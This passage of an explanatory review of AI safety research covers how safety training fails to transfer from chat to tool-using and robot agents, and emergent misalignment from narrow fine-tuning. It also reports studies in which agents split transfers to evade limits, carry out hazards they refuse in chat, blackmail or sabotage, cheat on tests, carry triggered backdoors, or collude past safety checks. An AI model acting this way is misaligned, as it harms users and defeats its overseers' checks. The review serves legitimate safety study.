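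Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough and that safety needs a fundamentally different approach. Their results make it unwise to assume that an agent is safe on new tasks because it is good at them. But an experiment with 24 training tasks and one small model can't show how much training on a wider range of tasks would narrow the gap.

### The same request in chat and with tools

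A second group of experiments keeps the request the same and changes whether the model can act. In a *paired design*, researchers give the same model the same request both when it is a chatbot and when it is an agent. The request, the model's knowledge and its safety training are identical in both settings, so any difference in its behavior has to come from the setting.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Specifications Matter* that Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2024, refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot. It refused 3% when the researchers added the usual text that turns a model into an agent.

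That text describes the agent's role, gives instructions for using tools, and specifies each tool in a code-like format. The team added these three parts one at a time and looked inside the model for a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured the separation with the AUC, the statistic that Epic used for its sepsis tool, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

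| Input to Llama 3.1-8B | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chat | 0.93 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent's input | 0.92 |
| Role and instructions added | 0.89 |
| Tool specifications added as well | 0.74 |
| The same specifications as ordinary text | 0.89 |
| The code-like format filled with nonsense words | 0.78 |

Most of the damage came from the code-like format. Nonsense in that format did almost as much damage as real specifications, and length made little difference. The researchers cautiously suggest that this may be because models see the format in training mainly when they are supposed to use a tool. Two other small models showed a similar pattern.

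The finding led to a simple remedy, in which the model first judges the request with the tools described in ordinary text and receives the code-like version only if it considers the request safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate from 23.8% to 70.6% without making the agents noticeably worse at legitimate tasks. The increase suggests that the models could recognise as unsafe many of the requests they had been carrying out.

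*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus pressure to comply. The researchers wrote 20 rules forbidding actions such as requesting protected health data, and a program checked every tool call against them.

The main measure is the share of requests a model refused in chat that led to a forbidden action once it had tools. Refusing few requests in chat does not by itself raise or lower a model's score. Qwen3-14B refused 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but with tools it took a forbidden action on about 150 of those 289, or 52%. Across the five models, this share ranged from 10% to 52%, and under pressure it reached 66% for Qwen.

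The smallest gap, 10% for Command R 7B, is less reassuring than it looks. The model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used its tools on only 40% of harmless requests.

The pairs in this study aren't perfectly matched either, because the prompts with tools name those tools and the chat prompts don't. This difference in wording may explain part of the gap. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the user's request unchanged. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), an earlier paired study that Gupta and colleagues build on, found a gap in every model it tested.

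Agents can also break rules when the user means no harm. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two older models on simulated bank transfers with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. When asked in chat to move $2,000, a model replied that this was over the limit. When given a transfer tool, it sent $1,000 twice, although the rules also banned splitting a payment. Violations reached 85% for one model when a request described the transfer as an internal adjustment. But in chat the models could only talk about a transfer, so a low rate of violations there is partly due to the design of the test.

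In this study, researchers who checked only the bank's balances would also have missed many of the attempts to make forbidden transfers. On requests that needed some arithmetic first, one model attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs when the bank blocked such transfers. When the bank allowed them, a forbidden transfer went through in 41% of runs.

### From chat to robot arms

Robots are a harder test, because a model may have to recognise a danger that the request doesn't mention. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time in text, but 19% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot by moving its grippers.

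The drop also occurred on a real robot, so simulation doesn't explain it. Under the same kind of control, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused all the requests in text, never refused when it controlled the physical arms.

Poor image recognition explains only part of the models' failure to refuse. Models often misidentified objects on camera, but telling them what the objects were didn't raise the refusal rate in the simulator. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 real-world trials and still tried to combine the two in 18 of those 21. In the 174 runs where a model agreed to put the can on the burner, the model never mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion, though the same models mention these dangers when asked in text.

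The effect can go in either direction. In one task, the robot was told to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. Two Claude models agreed every time a user asked for instructions in text, yet this task drew the most refusals when models controlled the real robot. In many of those cases, the models refused because the doll might have been a real infant.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) divides the change from chat to robot into six steps, from a model describing what an imagined robot should do to the model controlling a simulated arm one action at a time and seeing the result of each. The instructions are harmless in themselves, but the situation makes them hazardous. For example, the model is told to tidy a knife away when the only free surface is a child's toy box. The model always has the information that reveals the hazard.

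Over six models, the share of unsafe actions rose from 14% at the first step to 47% at the last. But the average hides a sharp division:

| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

Developers publish the weights of these three models. The other three, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, showed no measurable increase, which is good evidence that the gap isn't inevitable. Alt suggests that these companies' safety training may cover agents more broadly. That would fit the results, but outsiders can't check it.

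The three closed models had other problems. The two OpenAI models never complied when the operator insisted, but they left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished when acting step by step. The simulated robot caused some of those failures. Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 step-by-step runs, but did so in 54 more after the operator pushed back, usually with a simple reassurance.

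The models Sun and colleagues tested were all closed too, and every one refused less when it controlled a robot. The two studies used different tasks, prompts and, in most cases, model versions. A good result on one robot test therefore doesn't show that a company's model will pass another.

In 73% of the unsafe runs in *SayDo*, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) proposes a check based on this. Before the robot moves, the same model has to answer a separate question about whether to carry out the instruction. In the ordinary control loop, the model is prompted only for the next motion. Grover tested one model on one robot, with 15 hazardous decisions in each condition, so the result shows that there is a gap between the model's answers and its actions, but only roughly how large it is. Adding a safety reminder to the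 robot's ordinary instructions might also help, but Grover didn't test this.

### Training that does carry over

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) provide some of the clearest evidence that safety training sometimes transfers. They gave seven models with 3 to 12 billion parameters a tool that fetches a web page, and asked them to use particular pages for harmful purposes. At first, their results resembled those of the other experiments. In a third of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

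The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training contained no tool calls at all. In three models, harmful calls nevertheless fell sharply:

| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before | Fall in percentage points | Left after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 70.3% | 19.6 | about 51% |
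| Hermes 3 | 84.5% | 54.8 | about 30% |
| Mistral Nemo | 89.9% | 61.5 | about 28% |

These models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Llama 3.1-8B is the model whose refusal rate fell from 58% to 3% in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Its written refusals and its actions are evidently connected, though loosely.

None of the other four models gave a clear result. Two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one repeated fragments of tool calls, and one became less willing to do legitimate work. The team trained each model only once, so chance may have affected which ones succeeded. The tool could only read pages, and training that stops a model from fetching a page may not stop it from sending money.

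Counting tool calls can also make a model look safer than it is. Before this training, Mistral 7B made very few harmful calls, but when it made none, it often gave a harmful answer from memory. Nawal and colleagues therefore scored the final answers as well.

Developers can also train agents directly on when to act. *MOSAIC*, the method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), makes refusal one of the actions an agent can choose and has it reason about safety before each choice. This made most of the models in the study safer, including on tests of harmful tasks and privacy leaks that differed from the training. One cautious model became more useful but less safe. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes other methods that combine examples of refusing harmful jobs with examples of completing legitimate ones. Most of that work concerns agents with clearly defined tools, so it is weaker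 evidence about agents that navigate a screen by clicking.

Some training transfers much further. OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, then tested them on more than 50 independent benchmarks. The trained models did better on over 80% of these than models given the same amount of other training. Training that covered only health also brought broad improvements, which is a counterexample to the claim that safety learned in one narrow area stays there. However, a count of improved benchmarks doesn't measure how large the improvements were.

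The content of the training seems to matter, as well as the number of settings it covers. Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas that closely resembled one of its tests for misalignment. The model then did better on that test but no better on separate measures of misalignment. Such training can be harmful because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing it. Training on documents about the company's written principles and on stories about AIs that behave admirably did produce improvements that generalised.

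Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a related effect when they trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, before the usual safety training. Two models given identical safety training could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents described. Many rules can fit the same set of examples, and the documents seem to influence which one a model learns.

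### Model size, AI judges and suspicion of tests

Much of the evidence about tools comes from models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, but size alone doesn't seem to eliminate the gap. In Gupta and colleagues' study, a model with 70 billion parameters had a gap of 23%, less than half that of one with 14 billion but more than twice that of one with 7 billion. The robot experiments found large gaps in some of the most capable models available.

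Many of the tools were also simulated. Gupta and colleagues recorded tool calls without carrying them out, and Yu and colleagues used a simulated bank. A model might be more careful with a real account, or less careful if it had behaved well only because it suspected a test. Sun and colleagues' results for simulated and real robots matched closely, which is some reassurance, but the comparison covered only five tasks.

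The most important results don't depend on AI judges alone, so errors by those judges are less of a worry. Programs checked for forbidden tool calls, and the simulator's state determined what counted as unsafe in *SayDo*'s robot runs. A language model scored *SayDo*'s chat answers. Alt checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 48, but the model had marked only three of the 50 answers unsafe, so the check is weak evidence of how often it raised false alarms.

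If models suspect a test more often in chat than when they are acting, they may look safer in chat than they are. In *SayDo*, models with visible reasoning voiced such suspicions in 19% of runs that called for a single answer and 6% of runs where they acted step by step. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap. DeepSeek was unsafe in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. That 15-point difference is far too small to account for a rise from 2% to 80%. However, models don't always write down their suspicions, so the true effect could be larger.

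The evidence suggests that safety training often fails to carry over to new tasks, but it sometimes does so even when developers haven't trained for the new setting. Training on written refusals reduced harmful tool calls in three models, and lessons about health improved behaviour in other areas. Targeted training helps, but nobody can yet predict from the training alone how a model will behave in a setting that the training left out. Developers have to test the model there, and a general-purpose agent will meet more settings than anyone can test.

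These failures can occur even when a model isn't hiding its intentions. Most of them appeared when researchers changed only the format of a request or gave the model a way to take actions. Those changes are much smaller than going from a system with a single task to an agent that can attempt almost anything.

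## Experiments in which narrow training has broad effects

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, note that developers make most specialised models by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, or training it further on examples of one job, instead of training a new one from scratch. The fine-tuned model still accepts any text, but it might behave like a narrow system if fine-tuning changed only how it did that job. Several experiments have found that fine-tuning can change much more than how the model does its job.

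### Training a model to write insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first of these experiments, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) extended it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests that did not mention security, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. One answer, for example, copied a file as the user had asked, but also gave everyone on the computer permission to change it. The answers contained no warning or comment.

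The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman, and that a bored user take expired medicine. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times. Another AI model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. They also trained GPT-4o on other data for comparison.

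| Extra training for GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Insecure code, without telling the user | About 20% |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | No similar effect |
| Complying with harmful requests | No similar effect |

The comparison with a stated educational purpose is the most informative because the code was the same, so its flaws alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the implied intent matters, since it is malicious to give someone unsafe code secretly but not to supply it for a lesson.

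The 20% does not estimate how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer, because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the team picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. But a newer model, GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after the same kind of training.

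A company could easily miss the problem. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it could have passed a test that measured only refusals. Betley and colleagues also trained versions that misbehaved only when a message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. When they asked for answers formatted as Python code, they found misalignment even in models that had seemed unaffected.

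### How widespread the effect is

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects can cause broad misalignment, as training on insecure code does. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad advice about car maintenance listed robbing a bank first. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while insecure code had to make up 75% of the data.

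Some models are much more susceptible than others. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two showed the effect both times. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters each, but smaller models can be affected too. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on other data.

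The type of harm also varies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models, fine-tuned on 13 datasets, for eight types of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways, so a company can learn little from a single score about which harms to expect. Training on good answers to the same questions had almost no effect.

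### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A training set of bad medical advice fits at least two rules: "give harmful advice about medicine" and "give harmful advice". Nothing in the data rules out the second, so the model may learn it even if the developer wants a narrow change.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the general solution with the narrow one in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the answers in its training data. The researchers found that the general solution reached a lower loss, held up better when they disturbed the model slightly, and had more influence on how the model predicted the kind of text it had first learned from. This may be because a model that already distinguishes harmful from harmless conduct needs only one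 adjustment to become harmful everywhere, while the narrow rule also requires it to check the subject.

The narrow solution does exist, but to get the model to learn it, Soligo and colleagues had to add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the task + λ × KL

- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model.
- λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts.

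Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to an everyday question 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model does so 20% of the time. If every answer is classed as either harmful or harmless, the divergence is 0.20 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.01) + 0.80 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.43. If fine-tuning doesn't change the rate of harmful answers, the divergence is zero. Penalizing divergence on questions outside the task therefore raises the loss of the general solution.

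Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for an easier way to keep the change narrow. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the loss on the training data fell. They then trained one model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the adjustments changed over time, in the hope of finding a run that learned the task at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. Small differences between runs shrank as the researchers tested the models on more questions, so they were probably noise. This result fits Soligo and colleagues' account, but it covers only one model and one dataset.

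Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers people had posted online to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser extent. Data written by ordinary people can therefore cause broad misalignment, as can artificial data that researchers designed to be bad.

Wang and colleagues offer a related explanation. They separated GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2 million features and looked for those that fine-tuning on bad data had strengthened. The most important one responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. They suggest that the model learns many personas during its initial training, and that fine-tuning on bad examples brings out a malicious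 one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute both the persona account and the idea that different bad datasets produce the same internal change. The changes from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the changes from bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code pattern from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

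They found instead that the effect was strongest on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73. Rewriting the data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average. If the correlation holds generally, a developer could use the original model to predict which questions most need testing. The effect would still be broad, because a question about a different subject can be close to the training data in this sense.

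### Preventing and reversing the damage

Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early, a simpler defence than Soligo and colleagues' penalty. In their experiments, models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before misalignment appeared. In one run, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93% after 8 of 40 steps.

Betley and colleagues are more doubtful, because the model they followed kept improving at its task after misalignment had begun. Both findings can be true, since a company may be willing to give up the last few per cent of skill. However, Schreiber and Goldstein counted a stopping point as safe if they found no statistically significant rise in misalignment across 720 answers, a test that could miss a rare but serious fault.

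It may also be possible to repair a model afterwards. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on good health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the misalignment had come from code. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour also remained above their original level.

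Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about such repairs in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to restore it, and further bad advice did not have much effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. They studied only one fairly small model, so the result for GPT-4o may still hold. Still, anyone repairing a model should check that the good examples don't differ from the bad ones in some superficial way.

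### Good behaviour can spread too

Good conduct might spread from one subject to others, just as bad conduct can. The strongest evidence comes from the OpenAI paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues), which compared two models that shared 95% of their training. For the remaining 5%, one received standard training and the other trained on conversations about health, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. The second model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average improvement of 11 percentage points across all 19.

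On a test of whether models cheat when a programming task is impossible, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.40 (higher is better), a large improvement that still leaves a lot of cheating. The reward seems to matter more than the subject matter, since in a separate experiment with conversations from many fields, rewarding general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits brought no significant improvement.

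Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether good training protects a model from bad training later. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, a model that had learned the beneficial traits lost 0.07 points on a set of alignment questions, while a comparison model lost 0.46. But the comparison model had not received the same amount of earlier training, so the protection may come from longer training rather than from the traits.

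Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, found a similar spread in a 7-billion-parameter model. The model had no safety training and initially gave harmful answers to more than 90% of test requests. They trained versions of it on 500 safe answers to a single kind of request, either about harassment or about illegal acts, along with 500 ordinary helpful answers. The share of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points even in the least successful version, but at least a third of that version's answers were still harmful. Training on a full range of dangerous requests worked better.

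Good behaviour can also spread from conversation to action. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic models as agents that could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on 85 million tokens of similar scenarios cut the rate of misconduct from 22% to about 1%. The team got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of chat in which the model advised a user facing a moral dilemma. This improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the team did not rewrite the answers to fit the company's written principles, the rate was 19%.

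These results give developers a reason to include good examples whenever they specialise a model. They don't guarantee success, because the improvements were incomplete and nobody could have calculated their size beforehand. Experts surveyed before Soligo and colleagues' work had also failed to predict emergent misalignment.

### A specialised model and a system built narrow

A company therefore can't guarantee that a model is safe just because it was fine-tuned for a narrow task. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general model to write appointment letters. Safety tests of the original model are weak evidence about the new one, because fine-tuning may have changed its behaviour. Tests on appointment letters alone could miss harmful answers to other questions, which patients may ask if they can reply. The hospital can limit this risk by restricting the model's inputs and outputs. If the model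 only has to choose one of five appointment types, ordinary software can reject any other output, including harmful advice, though the model might still choose the wrong type.

A small network trained from scratch on one task has these limits built in. The ACAS Xu networks take in numbers such as distances and speeds, and can only score five advisories. Bad training data could make them give dangerous advice about turning, and mistakes in one situation might spread to others, but the networks cannot output opinions or medical advice. Emergent misalignment, as these experiments measured it, depends on the wide range of behaviour that a language model learns in its first stage of training. It does not require safety training, because Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had only been through that first stage. The persona account and the spread of good behaviour from health to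 programming would not apply to the ACAS Xu networks, but distribution shift and badly chosen targets still would.

Building a narrow system from scratch isn't always practical, though. Michaud and colleagues trained networks to decide whether 16 particular digits, each 0 or 1, contained an odd or even number of ones. None of 40 networks learned this from 2 billion examples of the puzzle alone. When the training also included four easier puzzles, each about four of the digits, 27 of 40 succeeded. Some narrow skills may similarly be hard to learn without broader training. The researchers call their puzzle contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

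Another option is to prune a general model, removing the parts that the task doesn't need. In small test networks, Michaud and colleagues found that wanted and unwanted skills often shared the same parts. Even after they pruned as much as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill, a little more training could often partly restore the unwanted one. They removed the unwanted skill more reliably when, before pruning, they gave the network extra training that pushed unneeded connections towards zero. A company that prunes a general model should therefore check that the unwanted skills are gone and that a short round of further training doesn't bring them back.

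## Proposals to rely on narrow systems instead of general ones

Several researchers think developers should not build highly capable general agents, at least until someone knows how to control them. They argue that people could get most of the benefits from systems that each do one bounded task, or that lack one of the properties that make a general agent dangerous.

### Many services instead of one agent

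*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes *Comprehensive AI Services*, a collection of AI systems that each provide a service, such as translating text or designing a machine part. One of these services is developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything people might want from a general agent.

Many writers had imagined that AI would improve fastest through an agent that keeps redesigning itself. Drexler argues that no such agent is necessary:

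1. Advances in AI let people automate more human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do themselves are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore speed up AI research too.
4. Separate tools can do this work and deliver finished products, so no system has to redesign itself.

If this is right, fast progress doesn't require a self-improving agent, but somebody might still build one.

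Drexler's main example of a safe service is translation. A translator receives a text, returns another and stops. Extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would improve its translations, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. So a service can have broad knowledge even though its task is bounded, and a translator that accepts any text is less narrow than the ACAS Xu networks.

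Drexler expects training to keep a service on its task, because developers select for quality and efficiency, and doing anything else wastes effort. This is less reassuring than it was in 2019, because off-task behaviour can survive training if it doesn't worsen performance on the training data, as happened when training on insecure code led GPT-4o to give harmful advice. Drexler also points out that developers can test a finished product thoroughly before release if it has a specific purpose and doesn't keep changing, which is still an advantage.

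### Avoiding three properties at once

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The 2026 Singapore Consensus uses the same analysis and is the source of most of the examples below.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
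| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Low | Low | High |
| A future car that drives better than any person | High | Low | High |
| A very capable chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| AGI | High | High | High |

The Consensus says the car would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because of its low generality. That is plausible, but a car that is under control in this sense can still drive past a stopped school bus.

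The Consensus lists ways to limit each property:

- *Autonomy.* Developers can run an agent in a sandbox.
- *Generality.* They can filter a dangerous subject out of the training data, or use *machine unlearning*, which suppresses what a model has already learned about it.
- *Intelligence.* They can use a model that is no more capable than the job requires.

The evidence for these tools is mixed. In one experiment, filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after the first stage of training did. But even unlearning methods designed to resist tampering have withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. These tools also remove much less generality than the proposals seem to need, since a model that knows nothing about viruses can still write code and send emails.

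Aguirre wants governments to enforce the limits. A developer whose system is high in all three properties would be liable for any harm it causes, even if the developer was not at fault. Ordinary liability would apply if the developer showed that the system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they can control it. Governments would also cap the computation used to train a model, initially at 10^27 operations, and how fast it can run.

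A fixed cap weakens over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If leading models improved at the same rate, after five years a model trained at the cap could match one that would have needed about 98 times as much computation at the start (2.5^5). Aguirre accepts that the cap might have to be lowered or replaced by rules based on risk.

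The properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether a chatbot still counts as passive if any customer can connect it to a web browser.

### Narrow agents and a Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, Cohen and colleagues propose a different division in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an agent needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals of its own and the ability to act. Removing any one of these, they argue, should prevent most such risks.

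Some proponents would limit a narrow agent's knowledge by training it only on data about its job, and limit its actions by letting it control only the equipment for that job, such as a laboratory robot. They think people might then use it safely, although some risk would remain.

They would also have a *Scientist AI* check what agents propose to do. This system would have no goals and would only estimate probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would answer questions by averaging over those theories:

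P(harm) = sum over all theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(harm, if the theory is true)

Suppose a laboratory robot proposes to heat a mixture, and two equally simple theories fit past experiments equally well. One predicts a 10% chance of an explosion and the other predicts none. The Scientist AI would estimate the risk as 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0% = 5%, and a laboratory with a limit of 1% would block the action. A network trained in the usual way might rely only on the second theory and estimate the risk as zero.

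The method also favours simple theories, usually by halving a theory's weight for each extra bit it takes to write down. If the theory that predicts the explosion is ten bits longer, its weight falls by a factor of 1,024 and the estimated risk drops to about 0.01%, so the laboratory would let the robot go ahead. The check's safety can therefore depend on the language in which the system writes its theories, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this language is an important question.

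The Scientist AI would not be a narrow system. Bengio and colleagues say it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so it would need very broad knowledge to check a general agent. Its safety would come from having no goals and few ways to act. But a user could make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers. The team would use another copy to screen questions and answers, and says technical measures need support from laws.

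They also warn that narrow AI systems could collude. For example, a safety checker in a drug laboratory might help the system that proposes molecules by passing ones it should reject. Drexler thinks that deceptive collusion would require unusual conditions and would be easy to disrupt, since developers can use several different systems that compete and criticise one another's work. That defence is weaker if every system is a version of the same general model.

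### Searching for a drug in two ways

The next table imagines a company looking for a drug that acts on a particular protein.

| Step | Chain of narrow services | One general agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the disease and budget | Managers decide | Managers decide and give the agent a goal |
| Find the protein's shape | A predictor turns the protein's sequence into a shape | The agent chooses a predictor or searches the web |
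| Propose molecules | A generator lists molecules that score well on a rule chosen by chemists | The agent writes the scoring rule |
| Screen for toxicity | A separate model scores the molecules and a toxicologist reviews the best | The agent decides which tests are enough |
| Make samples | A robot follows recipes that a chemist has approved | The agent orders chemicals and runs the robot |
| Test on animals and people | Ethics committees and regulators must approve | The same bodies must approve, perhaps relying on the agent's report |

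The last step is almost the same in both designs because, as Drexler notes, law and institutional rules already require human oversight of animal experiments and treatments for patients. The designs differ most in the middle steps. In the chain, chemists and toxicologists make the judgements, and no program can both spend money and use the internet. If a toxic molecule gets through, the company can find out who approved the scoring rule and who reviewed the results. With the agent, one program makes most of these choices and needs access to everything. The managers are still responsible for the outcome but may not know which choices led to it.

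A chain of narrow systems can fail even when each one meets its specification. For example, a generator might propose molecules that harm the heart while the toxicity model checks only for liver damage. Whoever connected the two programs would be responsible for the mistake.

Human review is also slow. If the generator proposes 10,000 molecules and a chemist spends a minute on each, the review takes about 167 hours. The company would soon want software to pick out the promising ones. If that software also began to change the scoring rule, choose the next experiment and spend the budget, the company would have combined narrow systems into a broad agent.

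### When services add up to an agent

Narrow systems could also combine into a general one without anyone planning it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them general. The agents might work together like the staff of a company, or coordinate through prices in a market. Testing each agent on its own could miss abilities that only the group has.

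Drexler agrees with much of this. The services are meant to be general when taken together, and he warns that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. His report says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. But he replies that being able to do anything is different from pursuing one goal. A city's businesses, for example, can supply almost anything without following a common plan.

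Aguirre also expects people to combine tools into systems that are general and highly capable as a whole. To keep control, people would have to understand the messages between the parts, even if the AI systems could communicate more efficiently in a form that people can't read. In the drug search, the generator could be limited to sending a list of molecules in a fixed format, which would leave little room for a hidden plan. But agents that write each other long messages are more flexible, so a company that imposed this limit would have a somewhat less useful system.

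### Do general models do the job better?

If general models do a job better than specialised ones, companies will be reluctant to give them up. The evidence from medicine is contradictory. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared general models with tools sold to doctors. *Nature Medicine* later published the study, and eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives these scores:

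| Test | Best general model | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 97.4% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Realistic healthcare conversations | 88.0% | 62.6% | 61.3% |

One peer reviewer of the journal version, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, saw "fundamental flaws" in the first draft's design and conclusions, according to the published reviews.

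Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence at work and had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had produced them. Each system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.

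The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company sent out the surveys. But OpenEvidence also ranked first among doctors who didn't have an account with it, and on a set of questions from elsewhere, though by a smaller margin. A bigger problem is that doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter in 83% of its comparisons. Doctors who judged the same pair also agreed only modestly more often than they would have by chance.

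Neither study shows which kind of tool is better for patients. The journalist Spichak reports a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on whether either kind improves their outcomes.

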